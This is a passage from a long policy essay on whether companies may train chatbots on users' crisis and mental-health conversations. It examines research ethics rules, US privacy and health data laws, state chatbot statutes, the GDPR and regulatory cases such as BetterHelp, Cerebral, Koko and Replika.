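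Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who benefits. Researchers shouldn't choose people because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate, and people whose words are already on a company's servers are among the easiest to reach. But the commission made an exception for research directly related to a group's own condition. A suicide classifier fits that exception, but the customer service software that Loris built from crisis texts doesn't. Pretraining a general chatbot fits it poorly, because most of the benefit goes to people who want help with emails and code.

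The Belmont Report also separates practice, which is treatment designed solely to help a particular patient, from research, which is designed to produce general knowledge. Training on Ruth's conversation isn't practice, because it does nothing for her. The company can argue that it isn't research either, because the aim is a better product. The commission advised reviewing any activity with an element of research in it, but it left experiments on society to a later body.

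### One set of transcripts, two answers

The Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with people (*Protection of Human Subjects*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), works as a series of questions, and the answer to an early one can mean that nobody asks the later ones.

Suppose a chatbot company has 10,000 crisis conversations. Software has removed the names but left stories like the one about the bakery fire. A university team with a federal grant wants to use the conversations to build a suicide classifier and publish the method. The company wants to fine-tune its next chatbot on them.

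*Does the rule apply?* The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. The university is covered because of its grant. The company is spending its own money, so its procedure normally ends here. Exceptions include research on some products that need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and research in Maryland, which extends the federal rules to privately funded research. The remaining answers show what would happen if the rule did apply to the company.

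Research means a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The university's project qualifies. The company's probably doesn't if the only aim is a better chatbot. It might if staff also plan to publish what they learn, but Ruth faces the same risk whether or not it counts as research.

A human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Ruth's message is private because she gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. It is identifiable only if the researcher can readily find out who she is. The university team has no names, so it may have no human subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* confirms that research on non-identifiable private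 information falls outside the policy. The company may have human subjects if its training team can trace a conversation to an account.

This definition has some odd results. A person who has died by suicide is no longer a human subject, so her conversations lose this protection. Ruth's sister, who never used the chatbot, could be a human subject because the message contains private information about her. Whether information is covered also depends heavily on what counts as "readily" identifiable. Federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and they have good reason to broaden it because AI agents can identify people from unsigned text.

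*Is the secondary use exempt?* Identifiable information can still be exempt if it is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identities, doesn't contact the people and doesn't try to re-identify them. Other exemptions cover some uses under medical privacy law and some government data. The exemptions for secondary use can apply to children's conversations too. A researcher who wrote to Ruth, even just to ask her permission, would no longer qualify for the exemption that forbids contact.

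*Can a board waive consent?* If no exemption applies, the board must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver
- they couldn't practicably do it with non-identifiable data
- the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare
- people will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate

Minimal risk means no more than the risk of ordinary life or a routine examination. Boards could reasonably disagree about whether crisis transcripts meet that standard, because a leak is unlikely but could lead to someone losing a job or a relationship. The condition about practicability is easier to apply. A crisis line can't ask anonymous callers for consent, but a chatbot company usually has an email address for every account, so it has a weaker case for a waiver.

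The Code of Federal Regulations also bars a review board from waiving consent for anyone who has refused a request for broad consent. This protects people who refuse, but it gives researchers who expect many refusals a reason not to ask. The rule also covers only identifiable information, so researchers may be able to avoid it by removing names.

Without a waiver, researchers need informed consent. They must put the key facts first, give people enough time to consider them and promise that refusing carries no penalty. A crisis line that makes callers accept research before they can talk to anyone would struggle to make that promise, so its research has to rely on an exemption or a waiver.

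If participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include additional safeguards. The rule doesn't specify them, though boards that regularly review such research should consider including a member who knows the group. Boards also shouldn't count the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research as research risks. A board might therefore decide that it can't consider whether a chatbot trained on these conversations could later harm someone outside the study.

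| Question | University with a federal grant | Company using its own money and users |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | Yes | Usually not |
| If it did, is this research? | Yes | Arguable |
| Is there a human subject? | Perhaps not, once the names are gone | Yes, if the team can link chats to accounts |
| Is the use exempt? | Probably, if there is a human subject | Possibly, if the team records no identities |
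| Could a board waive consent? | More plausible if nobody can contact the users | Harder, because the company can ask them |
| Must it add safeguards for vulnerable people? | Only if it needs full approval | Not in practice |

Both projects would probably go ahead without anyone considering that the writers were in crisis. The university would have to work through more questions first, and many universities would want their ethics office to confirm the answers.

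### Facebook and Koko

Two companies changed what people read and measured the effects without first getting approval from an ethics board. The Common Rule would treat what both companies did as an intervention, but it would not treat training on stored messages as one.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones.

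The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy, and that software analysed the posts so no researcher had to read them. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the company wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer also defended such experiments. Companies constantly change their products without knowing the effects, and Meyer argued that testing a change on some users can be better than imposing it on all of them.

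Critics replied that accepting a policy isn't informed consent. Forbes reported that Facebook's policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. The paper also describes no attempt to exclude people who were depressed, and a tiny average effect could hide a larger effect on a few of them. The journal later issued an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

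Hancock worked at Cornell University, which normally followed that rule. But Cornell's review board decided that Hancock wasn't directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only the results. A university and a company could therefore work on the same study without either having to put it through review.

Koko runs an online service where people who come for emotional support receive encouraging messages from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that helpers in a test had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. The helpers could edit or reject each draft. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature because, Morris said, simulated empathy felt empty once people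 knew about it.

Many readers were angry that people seeking help hadn't agreed to an experiment. In *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Neville (2025) also says Koko acted without their informed consent. Morris responded that the helpers had chosen to use the tool and that the messages included a note about the bot's involvement. He called the test a product feature and said that such a study at a university would have been exempt from the usual rules.

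That last claim is doubtful. The exemption for secondary use covers information that already exists, and Koko was sending people new messages. Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions, but only if the participants are adults who agree beforehand and the researcher has no reason to think they will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing. A board could have approved Koko's test anyway, perhaps with a plain notice at the start. The main loss may have been that nobody independent had to consider whether a notice was enough.

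Releasing a model trained on Ruth's message is also an intervention, though the training looks milder than either test because it changes nothing she reads that night. If the company releases the model to all users at once, it has no comparison group. Meyer's argument for careful testing would apply to the release too.

Some transcripts may reach a chatbot company without anyone deciding to share them. One volunteer counsellor at Crisis Text Line told Neville about pasting excerpts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for replies. If the volunteer had left ChatGPT's training setting on, OpenAI could have trained its models on a texter's words. Even a board that carefully reviewed the crisis line's research programme would not have known about this.

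### When the names are gone

Many companies have no ethics board to judge whether the risk of re-identification is acceptable, as Eysenbach points out. He also describes a 2024 paper arguing that, in digital mental health, removing names may not be enough to justify skipping consent. Its authors would still expect researchers to:

- produce knowledge of value to society
- share the benefits and burdens fairly
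- be open about how they use the data
- let people withdraw their data
- give those affected a say in the research
- report the results responsibly

There is good reason to accept most of this list, because removing names isn't enough. Without her name, Ruth's neighbours would find it harder to recognise her, but she might still be appalled if her words helped an insurer spot risky customers. Removing names also doesn't protect other grieving people, who could suffer if a model learned to treat all of them as emergencies.

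The duty to allow withdrawal conflicts with thorough de-identification, since a company can't find a message it has unlinked from Ruth's account. It could instead replace her name with a code and keep the key where the training team can't reach it, but the data would then be less anonymous.

Public datasets show how far the exemptions can extend. For *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues in Spain, Britain and the Czech Republic gathered more than 239,000 messages about mental health from 12 public datasets. They selected 2,252 to test how well chatbots handle crises, then released their data. In the United States, the same work could have been exempt simply because the messages were already public. One example in the paper reads, "Sometimes I wonder if everyone would be better off without me." If a real person wrote that, anyone can now download her words,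 which express almost the same thought as Ruth's.

The researchers had the good aim of finding dangerous replies, and they worked with clinicians and academics who had experienced mental illness. But the American exemption doesn't require anyone to ask how the messages became public or whether the writers expected them to. The Grok conversations that Google indexed would arguably have qualified for it too.

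### What the international rules would require

The main international guidelines cover some of what the Common Rule leaves out. In 2024 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, revised its Declaration of Helsinki on medical research. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, the new text calls for free and informed consent to foreseeable secondary uses of data, and for an ethics committee to approve and monitor the databases that hold the data. The Declaration applies to both named and re-identifiable data, so it would probably cover Ruth's bakery story.

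The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) covers databases that people may use for many purposes. Under the declaration, consent is valid only if people know about matters such as who will have access to their data, how the organisation protects their privacy and whether the data will be used commercially. They must also know that they may be unable to withdraw once their data is no longer identifiable. If someone couldn't consent when the organisation stored her data, the organisation should make reasonable efforts to ask for her consent once she can give it.

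The Declaration of Taipei applies beyond research. According to the World Medical Association's page about it, the drafters saw the main dangers in commercial, administrative and political uses of health data. A company therefore couldn't avoid the declaration by describing its work as product improvement. It might argue that a log of recipes, homework and grief isn't a health database. But that argument gets much weaker once the company pulls out conversations flagged for suicide risk and stores them together.

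The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) allow researchers to use health data unless people object, but only if people know about the arrangement, have enough information, can withdraw and have a real chance to refuse. In settings of heightened vulnerability, the guidelines require explicit consent instead. They also ask organisations that mine data such as search queries for health research to seek authorisation, and chatbot logs are similar to such data.

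American regulators allow some emergency research without consent, under FDA rules and a matching waiver from the Department of Health and Human Services, both from 1996. The exception covers emergencies such as cardiac arrest, when patients who can't consent need immediate treatment. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer participants the prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community and inform the public before the study begins and after it ends.

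| Rules | What a training set of crisis conversations would need |
|---|---|
| Helsinki (2024) | Consent to foreseeable secondary uses, or an ethics committee's approval if asking is impossible or impracticable |
| Taipei (2016) | Clear information about commercial use and withdrawal, approval from an ethics committee, and a later request to people who couldn't consent at the time |
| CIOMS (2016) | Explicit consent in most cases of acute distress, or a committee's waiver for valuable, minimal-risk research that isn't feasible otherwise |
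| US emergency exception | It would not qualify, because training can wait and offers the writer no direct benefit |

The Declaration of Taipei also has an exception for a serious and immediate threat to public health, if anonymous data won't suffice and an independent committee agrees. A company could argue that chatbots' bad replies to suicidal users are such a threat. It would then have to show that it needs identifiable conversations to fix them, which the published evidence doesn't establish.

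None of these international documents legally binds a chatbot company. The World Medical Association wrote the Declaration of Taipei primarily for doctors and encourages others to follow it. But chatbot companies hire doctors, and a psychiatrist who reads Ruth's conversation for OpenAI or Anthropic is one of the doctors it addresses. The association is revising the declaration, partly because of AI, and was still holding expert meetings in 2026 (World Medical Association, *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks*, 2026).

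### Well on Monday, suicidal on Friday

The Common Rule gives examples of people who may be vulnerable: children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people with economic or educational disadvantages. McKendree University's *Vulnerable Populations* compares this list with the one from before the rule was revised, which had "mentally disabled persons" instead of people with impaired decision-making capacity. The change helped because a person's decision-making can be impaired for just a week, even if their diagnosis is lifelong.

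The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to labeling whole groups as vulnerable. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), she describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and can remove. Being a woman isn't a vulnerability in itself, but living in a country that denies women control over reproduction adds a layer, and being poor there adds another. In later work, she pays particular attention to layers that trigger others.

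Suppose Ruth is coping on Monday, when she opens her account, and suicidal on Friday, when she writes about her sister. She belongs to none of the listed groups on Monday, and to one on Friday only if her ability to decide is impaired. Studies of capacity suggest that many suicidal people can still decide, so she could be in great danger without matching any example on the list. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a careful board could still protect her, but only if someone noticed the danger.

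On Luna's account, Ruth already has some layers of vulnerability on Monday. Her mother died recently, she has no therapist, and she hasn't seen the training setting. By Friday she can't sleep, nobody else is awake, and she thinks others would be better off without her. These layers add to each other. She tells the chatbot more because she has nobody else to talk to, and she cares less about who might read it because she feels like a burden.

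Each layer of vulnerability also suggests its own remedy, whereas a reviewer who just labels her vulnerable knows only that she is due some extra protection. If she hasn't seen the setting, the company can ask her clearly, and if she hasn't slept, it can ask later. If she has nowhere else to go, it can make sure she can refuse and still continue the conversation.

One of Ruth's layers of vulnerability remains after the crisis ends. By the following Monday she may be well enough to make any decision, but the company still has what she wrote on Friday. An employer or an ex-husband could use it against her years later. Reviewers would miss this risk if they considered only her state of mind on either day.

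A board can check a list of labels quickly, and the list makes it harder for a careless researcher to claim that nobody in the study was vulnerable. Identifying layers of vulnerability requires judgement, and nobody could examine the circumstances of a million users individually. A company can instead find the common layers in advance and design its defaults around them, which would also protect the people its suicide classifier misses.

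The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki moves towards Luna's view by recognising that vulnerability can come from "contextual and dynamic" factors as well as fixed ones. That description fits Ruth's week better than any list of vulnerable groups.

### Would review slow safety work?

If training on real conversations makes chatbots safer, time spent on review could hurt people. About 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new model would give a better reply to one in a hundred of them (an invented figure), delaying it by four weeks would mean 60,000 worse replies.

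The delay could be real, but review needn't take that long each time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one experienced board member can approve certain kinds of minimal-risk research without waiting for a meeting. Boards generally don't need to keep reviewing a study once only data analysis remains. A company could also ask a board to approve a standing procedure for crisis conversations, with limits on who reads them and what they are used to train, and return only when its plans changed.

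Some safety work doesn't have to wait. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the company can withdraw the model, change its instructions or train it on conversations that clinicians write. The 60,000 figure also assumes that training on real conversations improves replies, which no developer has publicly shown. A company that showed the board evidence of this would have a strong case for a quick decision.

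The quality of a review board matters more than its existence. American rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns aren't scientific and one from outside the institution, and bar members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Eysenbach would want a company's board to consist of independent academics with no stake in the company's success. Even that may not be enough, because an organization can fail to consult its board, as Crisis Text Line did when it didn't ask its committee about Loris.

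### Would protection leave people with worse tools?

A company that left every crisis conversation out of its training data to avoid trouble might build a chatbot that understood distressed people badly. Similarly, when medical researchers leave pregnant women or people with severe mental illness out of studies, doctors have to treat those patients with less evidence.

The CIOMS guidelines require researchers to include adults who can't consent unless there is a good scientific reason to exclude them. A representative must give permission, and extra limits on risk apply. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should now weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them. PREPARED, a European project on research ethics, asked for wording under which vulnerable people would be "fairly and responsibly included in research". It wanted to prevent their unnecessary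 exclusion, but also to spare them "a procession of researchers who all want to extract information".

The objection is therefore a good argument against banning these conversations from training, but a weaker one for taking them by default. Distressed people can benefit from a better suicide classifier even if it was trained only on conversations from people who agreed, as long as those people are numerous and varied enough. The argument also applies only to uses that help people in distress. The Declaration of Helsinki allows research on people in particularly vulnerable situations only if it responds to their needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Using Ruth's conversation could meet those conditions if it helped a chatbot recognise other people who feel like a burden, but not if it only made the chatbot better at writing advertisements.

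## Which privacy and health data laws apply?

American research rules rarely apply to a company that trains on its own users' messages. Privacy laws can apply whether or not the work is called research, but which ones apply may depend more on where Ruth sends her message than on what it contains. Suppose she sends her 2.40 a.m. message to a therapist on a therapy platform, to a wellness app, to a general chatbot and to a crisis line.

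### Four recipients in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law, and by spring 2026 Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive law on companion chatbots, as ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reports. Ruth has to rely on a medical privacy law (HIPAA), a consumer protection agency (the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC) and her state's laws.

| Recipient | Does HIPAA apply? | What else may apply | Could the recipient train on the message? |
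|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist on a platform | Usually | State rules on medical confidentiality | Yes, without asking her, once the platform has de-identified it |
| Wellness app with no clinicians | Rarely | The FTC and some state health data laws | In most states, if the company doesn't mislead her |
| General chatbot | Rarely | The FTC and some state health data laws | In most states, if the company doesn't mislead her |
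| Charity's crisis line | Rarely | Some state laws, but usually not the FTC | In most states, within the charity's own promises |

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical bills, and providers who send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. It also covers companies that handle patients' information for them, called business associates. If Ruth's therapist bills her insurer electronically, her message to the therapist is protected health information, but the same message typed into a consumer chatbot is not. If she connects her medical records to that chatbot, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but generally not the chatbot company's.

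Most crisis lines don't bill anyone, so they usually fall outside HIPAA, although a line that belongs to a community clinic may be covered. The FTC has little power over most charities. Federal law may therefore protect Ruth less when she contacts a crisis line than when she uses other services, even though she contacts the crisis line when she is in the most danger.

HIPAA lets a provider use identifiable messages without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include improving the quality of care. A platform could argue that this covers training a suicide classifier that alerts its own therapists. The argument is much weaker for training a chatbot that the platform plans to sell. If the main aim is to produce generalizable knowledge, the work is research, which needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver. But a platform can avoid these questions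 by de-identifying the messages first.

### Two ways out of HIPAA

One way to de-identify data is to use the safe harbour. The platform removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates, phone numbers, email addresses and most places smaller than a state. It must do this for the patient and for her relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify her from what is left.

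Ruth's story about the bakery fire shows how a list of identifiers can miss details that identify someone. The list doesn't mention bakeries or twins, though its last item, any other unique characteristic, might cover them. A platform that relies on software and never reads the result may not know that the story identifies her. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a company doesn't have actual knowledge just because it knows of studies in which researchers re-identified people.

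The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HIPAA doesn't define "very small" numerically. Expert determination suits conversations better because an expert can consider whether a story is unusual and whether an AI agent could trace it. However, two competent experts could reach different answers.

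Once messages are de-identified by either route, HIPAA no longer applies to them, because it protects only information that identifies someone or reasonably could. The platform can train on the messages, sell them or license them to a chatbot company. HIPAA requires neither consent nor ethics review for this, and gives patients no right to opt out. If a buyer outside health care later worked out who wrote a message, HIPAA generally wouldn't bind the buyer.

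American law and research ethics differ most on what clients must be told. Under HIPAA, a platform doesn't have to tell clients about a database of de-identified messages or its commercial uses. The Declaration of Taipei would have the platform disclose those commercial uses.

According to Proof News, Talkspace's chief executive told investors that the platform's data had helped train its chatbot, but didn't say how much of the data was used. The company's privacy policy mentions using chats to "develop new products". The policy lets people in the European Union opt out of some processing, while Americans can only request deletion. Teenagers who use Talkspace through New York City may have better protection, which would come from the city's deal with the company rather than from HIPAA. A city spokesperson told Proof News that the platform can use their data only to provide the service.

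### Why a transcript may not count as psychotherapy notes

HIPAA protects "psychotherapy notes" more strictly than other records. A provider needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose them, with a few exceptions. Ruth might reasonably assume that this protection covers everything she types to a therapist.

But the definition covers only notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what was said in a counselling session, and they must be kept separate from the rest of the medical record. A chat transcript fits this poorly because software records it automatically, the client writes about half of it, and it contains no analysis. The platform may also store it as part of the main record, which would disqualify it on its own.

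A therapist could argue that a transcript documents the conversation more fully than any note, and that a platform could store it separately. No court appears to have settled the point. For now, the therapist's two-line comment on Ruth's session may have more legal protection than the transcript.

### The FTC's cases and its orders to delete models

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including by companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sharing users' email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, after promising to keep health information private. BetterHelp had also displayed a HIPAA seal, although no government agency had reviewed its practices. It agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

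A year later, the FTC brought a similar case against Cerebral, which offers online mental health care. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had used tracking tools to send information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million. It also had to delete most data it didn't need for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless patients let it keep the data.

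In BetterHelp's case, the FTC argued that sharing health information without people's express agreement was unfair in itself, as well as a broken promise. Neither case concerned training, but the FTC could try the same argument against a company that trained on crisis conversations by default.

In other cases, the FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) had to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

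An order like this avoids the problem that nobody can reliably remove one conversation from a trained model. It would also have answered the question that Crisis Text Line and Loris left open, since the FTC had authority over Loris as a business, even if it had none over the charity. But these companies agreed to their orders in settlements, and no court has decided whether the FTC could force a developer to destroy a large general model because a tiny share of its training data came from users it had misled. A judge might find that disproportionate and order the company to delete only a classifier or a fine-tuned version.

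The FTC's power is also weaker when a privacy policy clearly discloses training, because the company hasn't deceived anyone in the ordinary sense, even if Ruth never read the policy. Changing the terms later is riskier. The FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting them to use existing data for AI may be unfair or deceptive.

In 2022, Talkspace's chief legal officer told three senators that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes", Proof News reports. Talkspace's lawyers might have to consider whether training a therapy chatbot on that data would contradict this statement. The company could reply that building a therapy chatbot is a therapeutic purpose, or that it made the statement to senators and not to clients.

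### Washington and Utah

If Ruth lives in Seattle, Washington's My Health My Data Act affects how the wellness app and the chatbot can handle her data. The act took effect for most businesses in March 2024. It covers information that can be linked to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, so it probably covers a suicide flag on Ruth's account as well as her words.

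The act requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting such data, unless it needs the data to provide something she requested. "Collecting" includes retaining data, drawing inferences from it and processing it in any other way. The company needs Ruth's message to answer her, but it doesn't need to train a model on it. A plain reading therefore suggests that training requires separate consent. A company can't obtain that consent through general terms of use or a misleading design, and a training setting that is on by default would be hard to defend.

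Washington's My Health My Data Act has no general exemption for charities, so it could apply to a crisis line run by one. Residents can sue over violations, which they can't do under HIPAA. However, the act excludes information that HIPAA protects, data that a company has properly de-identified, and some research data. No court appears to have decided whether the act applies to training AI models on chats.

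Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company presents them as able to provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe they can. With a few exceptions, the company may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information. It also may not use the messages to choose which advertisements to show users. It can be fined up to $2,500 per violation.

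Ruth's general chatbot might not meet that definition. Even if it did, the law restricts selling and sharing her messages, so it doesn't clearly stop the company from training its own next model on them. Utah does encourage companies to be open about this by giving them a defence against some claims if they keep and file a detailed written policy, with documentation of their training data and user data practices.

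### The state laws of 2026

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), although its list names only eleven. Most of the rules concern what a chatbot tells users. Oregon's law will require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation to refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). From January 2027, users will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation. Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

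None of those provisions limits training. They may encourage it, because a company that must detect suicidal thoughts has more reason to train a classifier on real messages. A law that requires companies to detect distress could also restrict how they use the conversations they find.

Some laws also leave out many chatbots. California's law doesn't apply to chatbots that can't sustain a relationship across several conversations or engage users emotionally, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The law also excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

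Two other laws that took effect in 2026 do address training, but mainly require disclosure. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Since July, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to tell people whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Ruth could learn from such a notice that a company trains on chats, but not whether it had used hers.

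### Children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

The amended rule requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that training AI is not integral, so a parent's consent to a homework app wouldn't be enough to let the company give a ten-year-old's messages to a model developer. Companies also can't keep children's information indefinitely.

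COPPA's separate consent requirement applies to disclosing a child's information to others. A company that trains its own model still needs a parent's consent to collect and use the information, and must describe that use, but it can ask for consent to everything at once. COPPA may not apply if a 12-year-old gives a general-audience chatbot a false birth date, unless the company learns the child's real age. It also generally doesn't cover charities.

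A 15-year-old who writes to a chatbot about self-harm is too old to be covered by COPPA. Researchers would normally need a parent's permission to use her message, but in most states the chatbot company can train on it without asking a parent.

### The same message in the European Union

If Ruth lives in Dublin, one law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers all four recipients. It applies to businesses, clinics and charities that process personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. If her name is replaced with a code, the GDPR still covers the message as long as the holder can link it to her.

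Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it considers the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. A crisis line that used old conversations to improve its triage could reasonably argue that this use was compatible. Using them to develop Loris's customer service software would probably fail this test. The GDPR presumes that reuse for scientific research is compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.

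Every use also needs one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. Chatbot companies that train by default usually rely on legitimate interests. Regulators then require the company to identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and balance that interest against people's rights (Velli, 2024).

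Making a chatbot safer for suicidal users is clearly a legitimate interest. The second step is harder, because the company would have to explain why conversations written by clinicians wouldn't be enough. At the third step, regulators would consider whether Ruth, talking to the chatbot at 2.40 in the morning, could reasonably have expected the company to train a model on her conversation.

Article 9 also prohibits using health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The table shows how the recipients might justify holding Ruth's message and what they would need before training on it.

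| Recipient | Likely Article 9 exception for helping her | What training would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist on a platform | Providing health care under a duty of secrecy | Her explicit consent, or a research exception in EU or national law |
| Wellness app | Explicit consent | Separate explicit consent |
| General chatbot | Explicit consent, which companies don't always request | Explicit consent |
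| Crisis line | Health care, explicit consent, or vital interests if she can't consent | Explicit consent, or a research exception |

Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, so a switch that is already on doesn't count. A company that trains on Ruth's chat because she never changed a setting must find another exception, and none fits well. Christakis notes that regulators think it is not enough to tell users not to share sensitive information while the product keeps inviting them to share it.

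The companies might counter that they train on conversations of every kind and don't set out to use health data. A court in Cologne took a somewhat similar view in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It thought Article 9 might apply to stray sensitive details in such a collection only once the person concerned asked for their removal. But that was an urgent, preliminary case about posts anyone could read, which are very different from a private conversation about suicide. Christakis points out that scholars and regulators have mostly studied data from the web, not users' conversations.

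### Does distress count as health data?

Ruth never names an illness. But the GDPR defines health data as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveals something about a person's health status, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this definition broadly.

In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, as when a partner's name suggests a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it said this protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it decided that an online pharmacy order for medicines is health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else.

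Together these cases make it very likely that Ruth's message is health data. A suicide flag on her account probably is too, even if the classifier is wrong. The argument is weaker for a message that shows only ordinary sadness, and the court hasn't ruled on any chatbot conversation.

Regulators also apply Article 9 to inferences. Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million over data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. The authority treated the data as information about their sexual orientation, according to a notice that Europrivacy (2026) republished. By analogy, a record that someone uses a suicide helpline might be health data even if no one has read their messages.

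A European Commission draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited health data to information that directly reveals someone's health status, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. That narrower definition might have excluded Ruth's message, but the Commission left the change out of the proposal it published nine days later.

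### What regulators have decided about AI models

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, deliberately or by accident. If they could extract some, the GDPR may apply to the model itself as well as to the training.

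The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then uses it with personal data still in it, regulators should decide case by case whether that use is lawful, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

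A company could therefore break the law by training on Ruth's conversation and still lawfully sell the resulting model. Regulators can, however, fine the company or make it delete the training data or even the model, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*.

The opinion explains when a company may train on ordinary personal data, but it leaves a large gap for crisis conversations. The board expressly excluded Article 9 and the compatibility of purposes from its scope, so the opinion doesn't explain when a company may train on health data or on messages that someone wrote for another reason.

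### Replika and the Rome judgment

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka that can act as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked it in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. *AI*, the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, lists three main failings before the block: Luka had not identified a lawful basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of checking users' ages.

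Luka also failed to identify a lawful basis for training. Its policy didn't link its legal grounds to specific uses or mention developing the language model behind the chatbot, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, an article for an association of privacy professionals. Luka couldn't rely on contracts with children, because children can't make binding contracts under Italian law. The policy was available only in English, even for Italian children.

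The decision shows that a company must at least explain its grounds for training on what people tell an AI companion. It doesn't establish whether any grounds would have been good enough. The Garante left that for a second investigation, in which it asked Luka about its training data, risk assessments and any anonymisation. The Garante (2025) noted that a legal challenge to the fine was pending.

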